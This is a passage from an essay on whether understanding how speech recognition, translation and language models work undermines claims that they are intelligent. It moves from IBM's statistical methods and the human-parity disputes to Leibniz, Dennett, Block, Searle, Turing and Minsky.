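Suppose a recording could be either "recognise speech" or "wreck a nice beach", which sound much alike. With invented but plausible numbers, the calculation looks like this:

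- recognise speech: 0.002 × 0.00001 = 0.00000002
- wreck a nice beach: 0.003 × 0.0000001 = 0.0000000003

"Recognise speech" scores about 67 times as high as the other phrase, even though the other phrase fits the sound better. A person would say that they knew what the speaker meant, but the recogniser chose the phrase by multiplying two pairs of numbers and taking the larger product.

A classical speech system needs four parts to do this on real recordings. The acoustic model supplies P(A | W). IBM's version cut the recording into slices a hundredth of a second long and labelled each with one of 200 sound symbols. It represented each word as a chain of hidden states. Each state has a probability of producing each symbol and a probability of moving on to the next state, so the same chain can fit slow or fast speech. The pronunciation dictionary lists the speech sounds in each word ("table"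 is roughly T, EI, B, L), which determines which chain to build.

The language model supplies P(W). IBM had hoped to base it on English grammar, and a linguist in the group promised to "just make a little grammar", but it never appeared. Instead, the group estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a large collection of text. Many perfectly good sequences never occur in the collection, and a probability of zero would make them impossible to recognise. The group therefore mixed in the counts for shorter sequences:

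P(word | previous two) = λ₃ f(word | previous two) + λ₂ f(word | previous one) + λ₁ f(word)

Here f is a frequency in the text and the three λs add up to 1. Suppose "a nice beach" never occurs, "beach" follows "nice" 0.1% of the time, and "beach" makes up 0.005% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is 0 + 0.0003 + 0.000005, or 0.000305. The last part, the decoder, searches for the word string with the highest total score. It can't try every string, so it works through the recording and keeps only the most promising partial answers.

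The patient clerk who could play Shannon's chess could do all of this too without knowing English, given the tables and an enormous amount of time. By 1984 IBM's system, Tangora, could take dictation in roughly real time, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, if users trained it on their own voices and paused after every word.

Pierce had been right that the sound alone isn't enough and that a listener must guess, but much of that guessing turned out to need only the previous two words. The word counts came from text by people who understood what they were writing, much as Deep Blue's formula contained what grandmasters knew about rooks. "Recognise speech" has the higher prior probability because people have had more reason to write it.

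Many speech researchers remained unconvinced. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), from Bell Labs, called transcription "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message. In *Speech recognition technology* (1995), Levinson still thought that machines were far from human performance and that catching up would take a revolution in thinking.

### The same formula for French

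In 1987 some of the IBM group turned to translation and found that they could reuse the formula from dictation with different letters. To translate a French sentence F, their program looked for the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E). The formula treats F as if the speaker had thought of an English sentence and it came out garbled. The language model for English works as it does in dictation, and a decoder again searches for the best sentence. A translation model replaces the acoustic model and the pronunciation dictionary, and estimates how likely an English sentence is to turn into a given French one. The translation model that the IBM team described in full in 1993 contains probabilities for how many French words each English word produces, which words they are, and where in the sentence they go.

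Jelinek says that none of the team spoke French when they began. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a program work out which words correspond. Take a toy example with two sentence pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At the start, the program gives each of the three French words a one-in-three chance of being the translation of any English word. It then divides the credit for each French word between the English words in the same pair. "La" appears with "the" in both pairs, while "maison" and "fleur" each appear with it once, so the probability that "the" translates as "la" rises to 0.5. The program divides the credit again using the new probabilities, and the figure rises to 0.6. As "the" becomes more likely to translate as "la", it becomes less likely to translate as "maison", so more of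 the credit for "maison" goes to "house". After enough rounds, the program has built a French dictionary entirely from counts of which words occur together.

Reviewers for a 1988 conference rejected the team's first results. One wrote that researchers had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The reviewer's history was roughly right. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) acknowledge in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* that Weaver proposed using statistics in 1949 and that researchers soon abandoned the idea.

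To translate the sentence about the box in the pen into French, such a program would need to choose between a phrase for being in a playpen and one for being in a writing pen. French people write about things being in playpens more often than about things being in ballpoints, so the counts would probably favour the right answer. What people write reflects facts about the sizes of objects. Bar-Hillel, who imagined somebody compiling an encyclopedia by hand, had not considered that a machine might pick up those facts from text. But a model that looks only two words back would tend to put the ink in the playpen as well, which is the sort of mistake Bar-Hillel's inkstand example would lead us to expect.

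### Chomsky and Norvig

Noam Chomsky, the period's most influential linguist, thought the success of such methods was irrelevant. At an MIT symposium in 2011, he said the field had adopted a notion of success new to science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, replied at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*.

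As Norvig reads him, Chomsky holds that science looks for underlying principles, and that a model with billions of numbers offers none. In this reading, Chomsky also thinks the model gets its results in the wrong way, because people start with a meaning, give it a grammatical structure and then put the structure into words, without consulting a table to decide on the third word. Chomsky had argued since the 1950s that word-sequence models can't even capture grammar. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", "fiddles" depends on "she", and a speaker can put any number of "evers" between them. With enough "evers", "she" falls outside the fixed number of preceding words that such a model uses.

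Norvig accepts this last argument but says that it applies only to models of that kind, and that other probabilistic models do include grammatical structure. He thinks some of Chomsky's other early objections were mistaken. Chomsky had called the probability of a sentence a useless notion because any new sentence would have a probability of zero, but smoothing of the kind IBM used prevents this. Chomsky had also said that people had never encountered either "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse, though only the first is grammatical. Norvig trained a crude word-sequence model on books published before 1955, and it made the grammatical string about 10,000 times more probable.

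Norvig concedes more than his tone suggests on the main question, whether accurate prediction amounts to explanation. One of his examples is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In counts from a trillion words, the exception lowers the rule's accuracy from 79% to 75%, because words like "science" and "species" are so common. A bigger table of letter sequences would be more accurate. But Norvig comes close to Chomsky's complaint when he grants that such a table would offer no concise insight into how spelling works, and that this would take a model of sounds, syllables and word origins.

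Norvig is more persuasive about listening. Chomsky mostly studied how people produce sentences, and speakers already know what they want to say. A listener receives a noisy, ambiguous signal and has to decide what the speaker most likely meant. If so, weighing probabilities is part of the task for both people and machines. This doesn't mean people use trigrams, and Norvig says nobody seriously proposes that they do.

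The two men agree that IBM's method is not how people use language. They disagree about how much a working system can teach linguists, and the answer doesn't affect how many mistakes a recogniser makes. At most, Chomsky's criticism shows that linguists should look elsewhere for explanations. It doesn't show that statistical systems can't do much with language, though it is sometimes quoted as if it did.

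### One network in place of four parts

In the 2010s researchers began to train a single neural network to do the whole job. Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, built a speech recogniser with a "listener", which converts the sound into a sequence of numerical summaries, and a "speller", which writes the transcript one character at a time. An attention mechanism determines which stretch of sound most influences each character. The network estimates

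P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

where x is the sound and y₁, y₂ and so on are the characters. Having produced "recogni", it gives a probability to every possible next character, using the sound and everything written so far at once.

The parts of the merged network correspond only loosely to those of the old design. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) compares the listener to an acoustic model, the speller to a language model and the attention mechanism to the step that lines up sounds with text. In the classical system, an engineer who wanted to know why "recognise speech" had been chosen could look at the two factors and see that the prior had made the difference. The merged network has no separate prior to inspect. Training adjusts all the connection strengths together to make correct transcripts more probable, and knowledge of pronunciation, vocabulary and common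 phrases ends up spread among them.

At first the merged design was worse. Chan and colleagues reported that their network got 14.1% of words wrong on a set of Google voice searches, or 10.3% when a separate language model re-ranked its best guesses, compared with 8.0% for the leading system of the older type. Translation switched faster, and by 2018 neural networks were the standard method.

Such a network is still a long series of multiplications and additions, but so is a chess network, and that description doesn't explain why a speech network wrote "speech" rather than "beach". The four-part account of earlier systems did explain such choices, which made it satisfying. People who say that speech recognition is "just" looking up word probabilities are therefore describing those earlier systems.

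### Claims of human parity

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that a Microsoft system had caught up with professional transcribers on recorded English phone calls. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. On Switchboard, a set of conversations between strangers on assigned topics, the system scored 5.8% and the transcribers 5.9%. On CallHome, where friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, the scores were 11.0% and 11.3%. Unlike the merged networks, the system still had separate acoustic and language models and a decoder, so it fit the outline from the 1970s, although both kinds of model now used neural networks.

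IBM doubted Microsoft's figures for human error. Microsoft had added the test recordings to a contractor's weekly workload without comment, to see how well transcribers do on an ordinary day. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three people transcribe the calls, listening several times, and a fourth check their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's newest system came close on Switchboard, at 5.5%, but did much worse on CallHome, at 10.3%. Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, so systems could have learned their voices.

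| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers, as measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best transcriber, as measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Both teams may have measured what they intended to measure. A machine could match a busy professional and still do worse than a careful one, and the phrase "human parity" doesn't specify which of them the machine matched.

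Two years later, Microsoft claimed human parity in translation too. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a neural system's output was as good as professional translation, meaning that there was no statistically significant difference between the two when raters scored single sentences.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the same translations by asking professional translators to compare the human and machine versions, sometimes sentence by sentence and sometimes as whole articles. When judging how accurately single sentences conveyed the meaning, the translators preferred the human version in 86 of 189 cases, not counting ties, about what chance would produce. For whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178. When judging only the quality of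 the English, they preferred the human version in both formats, by 106 to 66 for sentences and 99 to 44 for articles. The study was small, with four raters for each question, and the raters often disagreed.

A reader who checks a translation one sentence at a time can miss some mistakes. In an article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might seem acceptable in isolation, but a reader of the whole article would think there were three apps. Anyone who knew that the machine translated each sentence separately could have guessed where to look for its mistakes.

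### Where the two abilities stand now

Language models have since taken over much of translation, and they can read a whole document at once. The change shows in the titles of reports from WMT, the conference that runs the field's main yearly evaluation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites them: in 2023 language models were "not quite there yet", in 2024 translation was "not solved yet", and in 2025 it was "time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". *Beyond Prompts* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title refers to "the era of human-level systems". Titles don't measure translation quality, but organisers who worry that their tests are too easy have the opposite problem to ALPAC's.

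Researchers have also begun using language models to judge translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on some evaluation tasks, the models' judgments match those of human judges as well as the human judges' match each other. Agreement between human judges is the only standard available, but it may be a modest one, given how much Läubli's raters disagreed.

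People now routinely use speech recognition to dictate text, caption videos and transcribe meetings. Microsoft and IBM competed on transcribing English phone calls, so their error rates are a poor guide to how well today's systems transcribe speech in a crowded kitchen or in a language with few recordings.

Current chatbots can translate "pen" correctly in little John's story and, if asked, justify the choice by the size of a toy box. The story has been famous among translation researchers for more than sixty years, so the chatbots' training text probably includes discussions of it, and similar new sentences would be a fairer test. But Bar-Hillel's prediction that no imaginable program could do this was wrong. His point that translation depends on facts about the world has held up better, since systems became good at it as they became able to use such facts, which they got mostly from text.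 Anyone who concludes that translation never needed understanding has to explain why the early systems, which plainly had none, made errors such as "maritime piglets".

### Did explanation lower anyone's opinion?

Opinion of these systems fell several times, in most cases for an obvious reason other than people learning how they worked. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, recounts that it made the front pages of the major American newspapers and raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Twelve years later those hopes had collapsed. In a news report on ALPAC's findings, Nelson (1967) wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". People could read the output and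 be disappointed without understanding the programs. ALPAC noted that the 1954 sentences were more readable than the output of a decade later, because the early demonstrations had used simple or specially selected text.

Läubli's raters likewise thought less of the machine's translations when they saw more of the text, though nobody had told them how the machine worked. Solving the differential equations that Bar-Hillel mentioned in 1952 stopped seeming to require a gifted brain once machines could do it quickly, and he didn't suggest that the public had studied the method.

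The clearest reactions to an explanation come from specialists. The reviewer who wrote about crude force objected to how IBM's program worked, and so did Chomsky when he criticized probability tables. Their complaint resembles the one about brute force in chess. But both were judging whether the work was good science rather than how well a machine translates, and two critics don't represent the public.

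People could have stopped being impressed by dictation simply because they got used to it and saw it make mistakes, such as getting friends' names wrong. To measure the effect of an explanation separately, a researcher would have to show the same transcripts to two groups and explain how the recogniser works to only one.

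## Does understanding the parts show that the whole is not intelligent?

Whether explaining a machine lowers people's opinion of it is a question for experiments. Whether it should is partly a question of logic. People who say that a program "only multiplies numbers" rarely spell out their reasoning, but it usually amounts to this:

1. No part of the system is intelligent.
2. The system is nothing but its parts.
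3. Therefore the system is not intelligent.

The clerk who could carry out Shannon's chess program doesn't need to know what a good position looks like, and a circuit that adds two numbers requires even less understanding. But unintelligent parts don't show that the whole is unintelligent, because a whole can have properties that none of its parts has, as when a novel tells a story that no single letter tells.

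Some properties carry over from parts to wholes. If every part of a gate is iron, so is the gate. But a gate can be too heavy to lift even if each of its parts is easy to lift. Anyone who concludes that a system is unintelligent because each of its parts is unintelligent needs a further reason to think that being unintelligent is like being iron, and not like being easy to lift.

The phrase "nothing but its parts" makes it easy to overlook the difference between understanding the parts and knowing what the whole can do. A box of loose components can contain every part of a radio, but it can't pick up any stations. The phrase is true of radios, computers and brains only if it includes how the parts are connected, and in that case nobody can find out what the whole can do by examining the parts one at a time.

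### Leibniz's mill

The oldest well-known argument like this one is a thought experiment in section 17 of the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *Monadology* (1714). Lodge (2014) quotes it in full in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*. Leibniz asks us to imagine a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive, and then to imagine it scaled up until we can walk inside, as we would into a mill. Inside, we find parts pushing one another and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that we should look for perception in a simple substance, one without parts, and not in a machine.

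Leibniz himself designed a machine that could multiply. A visitor to a mill-sized copy of it would also see only wheels turning one another, even though the machine was multiplying. To recognise the multiplication, the visitor would have to know which wheel positions stand for which numbers.

Leibniz could have accepted this, because he objected to attributing a mind to a machine, whatever tasks it could do. Stewart Duncan's *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* discusses an earlier version of his argument, from a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle. In it, Leibniz allowed that a machine might produce "the most wonderful things in the world" and denied only that we could ever understand how it might perceive them.

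In the same letter, Leibniz gave a reason why having parts should matter. A mirror image can represent a scene very accurately, but the mirror doesn't perceive the scene, and he thought that traces in a brain could be no more accurate than the image. He defined perception as the representation of many things in something that has no parts. A brain has parts, so by this definition it cannot perceive, however well it represents things. This fills the gap in the argument only for people who accept the definition. Duncan points out that it had no chance of persuading John Toland, the materialist whose views Leibniz was criticising.

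Leibniz argued differently in the preface to his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, where he wrote that thought can't be natural to matter because we cannot conceive how sizes, shapes and motions could combine to produce something that thinks. But he had already warned, in another reply to Bayle, which Lodge quotes, that failing to conceive of something doesn't prove it impossible unless we can also show where it conflicts with reason. Bar-Hillel also made the mistake of treating what he couldn't conceive of as impossible, in his case about machine translation.

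### Why the parts have to be simple

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we should hope to find unintelligent parts. If we explain eyesight by saying that a little man in the head looks at pictures from the eyes, we still have to explain how the little man sees. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, traces this view to Dennett, Jerry Fodor and others. They compared explaining sight by a little man who sees to a joke in Molière about a potion that puts people to sleep because it has the power to put people to sleep. They still allowed little men in the head, or homunculi, as long as each was less capable than the person it helped to explain.

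In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett described dividing an ability into jobs, giving each to a less clever homunculus, and then dividing those jobs again. Eventually the homunculi have so little to do, such as answering yes or no when asked, that a simple machine can replace them. A programmer can divide Shannon's chess design in this way until only circuits switching on and off remain.

If Dennett is right, anyone who argues that a system made of unintelligent parts can't be intelligent has to reject every possible explanation of intelligence. An explanation that ends in intelligent parts leaves their intelligence unexplained, and by this argument, one that ends in unintelligent parts would show that there was no intelligence to explain. McDermott used the same reasoning to defend Deep Blue. It also answers the saying that opens Weizenbaum's ELIZA paper, that to explain is to explain away.

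Sober thought that Dennett's rule needed a limit. An animal may digest its lunch because a parasite in its gut can digest. That explains what happened to the lunch, but not what digestion is. Likewise, if surgeons discovered an intelligent little man running someone's body, the discovery would explain a great deal about how that person avoids walking into walls and makes witty conversation, but not what seeing is. So an explanation of one particular performance can correctly end in something intelligent. For example, Deep Blue may have played a certain opening move because a grandmaster had put it in the opening book.

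Dennett's reasoning also can't show that any particular machine is intelligent, because a toaster has only unintelligent parts too. Intelligent systems must differ from toasters in what they do or in how their parts work together to do it.

### Block's table of conversations

In 1950, Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Many readers took him to mean that any machine that behaves well enough is intelligent, however it works. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block refined this view into a definition of intelligence in conversation as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. To attack the definition, he described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

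A large team of clever programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always makes sense. The list is finite because a person can type only so many strings of letters in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is over.

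Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that conversation. He compared the machine to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for one grandmaster to move, plays the same move against the other, and carries the reply back. We think he is a genius until we learn his method, which he found in a comic book.

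In these cases, learning the mechanism should change our minds. However strong Jones's moves are, they are no evidence that he is good at chess, because somebody else did the thinking. The reason is not that his method consists of simple steps or that we understand it. Block wrote that a machine's intelligence would be its own if engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents.

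Block also denied that a machine has to work the way people do to be intelligent. He imagined meeting Martians who behave just like us, contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians were therefore not intelligent. His argument rules out some mechanisms without requiring any particular one, and it doesn't support the idea that intelligence must stay unexplained.

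The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Block himself estimated that there are roughly 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, assuming 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences per conversation. That is far more than the number of particles in the universe or Shannon's 10^120 chess games. Block answered that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, which a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute.

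But the table can't exist, which matters a great deal when judging real machines. A machine that talks sensibly for an hour about any topic the interrogator chooses cannot be looking up whole conversations, so it must be using a more efficient method. Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert the kind of explosion of possibilities that makes the table impossible. Someone could repair the definition by requiring sensible replies without an explosion. Block replied that this concedes his point, since it puts a condition on how the machine works. He also doubted that the condition would distinguish people from tables. People may only postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes, and a smaller table with some of ELIZA's tricks might postpone it for the length of a short test.

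*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) proposes treating Block's table as the null hypothesis about language models, the unexciting explanation that researchers should try to refute. It is a reasonable hypothesis to test, because neural networks can memorise an enormous amount. They can even learn the answers to millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to discover. If the training text included the questions on a test, a high score is weak evidence of anything beyond memorisation. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can also combine patterns in new ways, so they are more than tables. Researchers can check whether a model is more than a table by asking questions whose answers it can't have stored. They have no comparable way to check the complaint that none of the parts is intelligent, because it is equally true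 of every system.

### The Chinese room

John Searle, who called Deep Blue a hunk of junk, had already argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no computer program is enough for understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story Searle describes, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could answer such questions because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that it literally understood the stories.

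Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches contain the background information about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since a person could follow the rules of any program and understand nothing.

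The main reply is that the man in the room is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rules, the stored symbols and the scrap paper, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a triangle is triangular although its sides are not. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

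That answer assumes that nothing inside a person can have an ability the person lacks, which isn't true in general. For example, people's brains judge distance partly by comparing the images from the two eyes, but many people could not do the geometry if asked. Some defenders of the reply say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which. But a system that can answer any question about hamburgers in Chinese may know more than that, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

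Even people who side with Searle have no reason to think less of a program after someone explains it. His argument applies equally to every program, so they should deny that a program understands before they know how it works. Block's argument, by contrast, depends entirely on how the program works. Searle thought that brains are machines and that they understand because of causal powers that no program has by itself, so his objection wasn't that a program's parts are simple. Since the Chinese room gives perfect answers, we can't use his argument to predict which tasks a computer will fail at.

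### "Just" statistics, "just" the next word

Most people who dismiss a machine's abilities describe the machine in plain terms and put "just" in front of the description. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which is concluding that a system lacks a mental capacity only because someone can describe its operations in simpler, non-mental terms. Their targets include claims that language models can't have some capacity because they merely do statistics, linear algebra or next-word prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is just hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is just neurons firing.

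Millière and Buckner accept that one can validly argue from a description of how a system works that it lacks some capacity, if there is evidence that a system fitting the description is inherently unable to have that capacity. This condition is met by the complaints that IBM's trigram model couldn't handle grammatical agreement between distant words and that ELIZA couldn't notice contradictions, because each failure follows from how the program works.

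Saying that an AI system "is just linear algebra" doesn't identify anything it can't do. Depending on the numbers, the same operations can recognise a fortress in chess, transcribe a phone call or produce gibberish. To turn the remark into an argument, a critic would have to find something that no arrangement of multiplications and additions of the relevant size could do. Critics have sometimes found such limits for particular designs.

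Pointing out the fallacy doesn't prove that a system has the capacity in question. A piano can produce harmony although it consists of hammers and strings, but a particular piano may be badly out of tune. Millière and Buckner think general facts about a language model, such as its design, size and training goal, usually can't settle what it can do. Researchers have to test how the trained model behaves and examine what happens inside it.

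The most common description of this kind is that a language model is "just a next-token predictor". A token is a word or a piece of one. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The description accurately captures how the model learns and writes. It learns by predicting tokens, and it writes an answer by producing one token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

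In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why people who want a hard-headed description of a language model call it a token predictor, when they could go further and call it a number cruncher that has nothing to do with words. People don't go further because training adjusts the model's numbers to make it better at predicting words. But companies then train their models further to answer questions, give advice and take a suitable tone. If the goal of training is a reason to call the model a word predictor, it is also a reason to call the finished product a question answerer.

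Grzankowski and colleagues support this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the manufacturer added colours and moulds, so it became a toy. WD-40 is a liquid for driving water out of machine parts. Many people also use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that its makers have changed the formula to lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues consider it still just a water displacer. They think language models are more like Play-Doh.

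The comparison may settle what a language model is for, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. WD-40 loosens a stiff hinge whatever its makers intended. By this test, a model that has completed only the first stage of training would count as "just" a predictor, even if it already had much of the knowledge the finished product uses.

They also imagine two language models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The baseball model can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so that description can't explain why they are good at different things. To explain that, we need to know which connections between words each model has learned.

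Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, according to which natural selection works only on genes. Genes do get copied, but to explain which genes spread, biologists also have to study how whole genomes and organisms function. Similarly, a model does assemble a paragraph token by token, but someone who knows only this could not explain why the paragraph makes sense.

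### Is intelligence partly in the observer?

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that a machine is either intelligent or not, regardless of who observes it. If intelligence depended partly on the observer, explaining how a machine works could make it less intelligent without revealing any flaw in it.

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. He argued that we are not tempted to imagine intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out the rules it follows, does not.

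Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, points out that Turing next described an experiment, the earliest version of the Turing test. It needs two rather poor chess players and an operator who follows a chess program with pencil and paper. One player, in a separate room, receives moves and has to work out whether they come from the other player or the program. Turing said he had tried something similar and that it may be quite hard to tell. In the same report he wrote that playing against such a program gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

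Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, takes this to mean what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, where whether the concept applies depends partly on how observers react. On a response-dependent theory of colour, for example, something is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Proudfoot's version for computers is roughly that a machine is intelligent if, in the real world, it seems intelligent to an average interrogator in a conversation test with no limits on the topic. Turing offered the test only as a sufficient condition, so a machine that fails might still be intelligent.

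The reference to the real world is meant to exclude Block's table. In a 1952 radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman remarked that a computer could find the best chess move by analysing every variation, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. Proudfoot notes that McDermott has since suggested that a table big enough to pass the test might be computationally equivalent to a very clever program, in which case its success would not be a false positive.

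Block objected to letting human judges decide, because people are easily fooled. ELIZA impressed some of its users, and it would be strange if a machine's intelligence depended on how gullible they were. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, answers that a concept that depends on observers' responses can still be objective, because not every observer's reaction counts and the machine's own properties matter too. For example, a tomato doesn't change colour when someone looks at it under a green lamp.

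Proudfoot's theory makes intelligence depend on observers, but if only normal observers count, it gives no support to people who think less of a machine once they know how it works. Turing's average interrogator is not an expert on machines, and Turing agreed with Newman that the interrogator may not look at how the machine works and criticise its method. The man who has found out the rules therefore resembles the person with the green lamp, and his lower opinion doesn't count against the machine.

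### Minsky and the Lovelace Test

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that "intelligence" seemed to him to mean little more than the performances that we happen to respect but do not understand. He compared it to depth in mathematics, where a theorem can come to seem trivial once we really understand its proof.

Minsky went on to warn against giving up on machine intelligence, though people sometimes quote the remark as if he were doing so. He wrote that programmers who look for the intelligence in a program find only trivial operations, but should not infer that computers can't think. People may also seem less mysterious once we understand how they work.

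In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci published a test that a machine can pass only if its designers cannot explain how it produced some output, such as a story. They called it the Lovelace Test, after Ada Lovelace, who claimed that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Anyone else with the designers' knowledge and resources must also be unable to explain how the machine produced the output, and the process must be one the machine can repeat, not a hardware fluke. BRUTUS, a story-writing program that Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built, fails because they know how it produces its stories.

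Turing had discussed a weaker requirement, that a machine should be able to surprise us. He wrote in 1950 that machines surprised him very often, but admitted that this was sometimes only because he had calculated carelessly. He took surprise more seriously when it came from a machine that had learned. In a 1951 talk that Proudfoot quotes, he said we should be pleased by such a surprise, as a teacher is when a pupil does something that nobody explicitly taught. He was inclined to say that the machine had originated something if its program did something interesting that we had not anticipated. The Lovelace Test is harder to pass, because a machine fails if its designers are surprised at first but then work out what happened.

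Whether a program passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. The designers of a neural network can, in principle, list every multiplication that led to an output. If that is enough, no ordinary program can pass. If they must also explain in understandable terms why the network produced this output and not another, a network that reads handwritten postcodes might pass, though nobody would call it creative. A program that passes could also fail later without being changed, because someone had found a good explanation of its output. The test therefore measures how well the designers understand their machine, not how inventive the machine is. Their understanding is still worth measuring, especially when they are responsible for the machine's safety.

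### What if neuroscience were finished?

Suppose neuroscientists could trace, cell by cell, how a surgeon decides where to cut. Every step would be chemistry and electricity, and no cell would understand surgery. If a whole cannot be intelligent when none of its parts are, then the surgeon is not intelligent. This conclusion follows even without the tracing, since nobody believes single neurons are intelligent. Anyone who thinks the surgeon is intelligent must therefore either reject the same argument about machines or find a relevant difference between machines and brains.

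Minsky's phrase makes more sense as an observation about when people feel inclined to call something intelligent than as a definition of intelligence. If it were a definition, the surgeon would stop being intelligent once the neuroscientists published their work, except to people who had not read it. Yet the operations would go just as well as before.

Turing expected people to react to an explanation of the brain as they do to an explanation of a machine. In a 1952 discussion, he said that as soon as one can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, one regards it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. He may have been right about the reaction. A neuroscientist who had traced every step in a surgeon's brain might feel less awe at the surgeon's skill, but the research would be no reason to choose a different surgeon for an operation.

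The response-dependent view does better at first, because an average judge talks to the surgeon and doesn't look at recordings of neurons. But it runs into difficulty once everybody, including the average judge, has learned the neuroscience. Proudfoot could specify that the judge must not know the mechanism, much as we specify daylight for judging colours. However, a tomato looks just as red to someone who has studied optics, whereas Turing thought that the appearance of intelligence often disappears when we learn the rules. A critic can fairly ask why we should accept the less informed judge's verdict over the better informed one's.

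Block considered a harder possibility, that people might work like his table. He wasn't sure what he would say then. If "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, he would have to admit that the table was intelligent too. But he didn't think people could work this way, since someone would have had to record replies to his arguments in advance and put them into his readers' brains. If neuroscientists did discover this, we would have good reason to reconsider human intelligence. The reason would be that people had been repeating other people's answers, not that we could explain how they think.

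A sceptic could reply, without contradiction, that intelligence was always supposed to be something no mechanism could explain, and that a complete neuroscience would show that nobody had ever been intelligent. But a surgeon would still be able to deal with an unexpected bleed, and most other people would not, so we would need another word for the ability we used to call intelligence.

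## When learning the mechanism should lower the estimate

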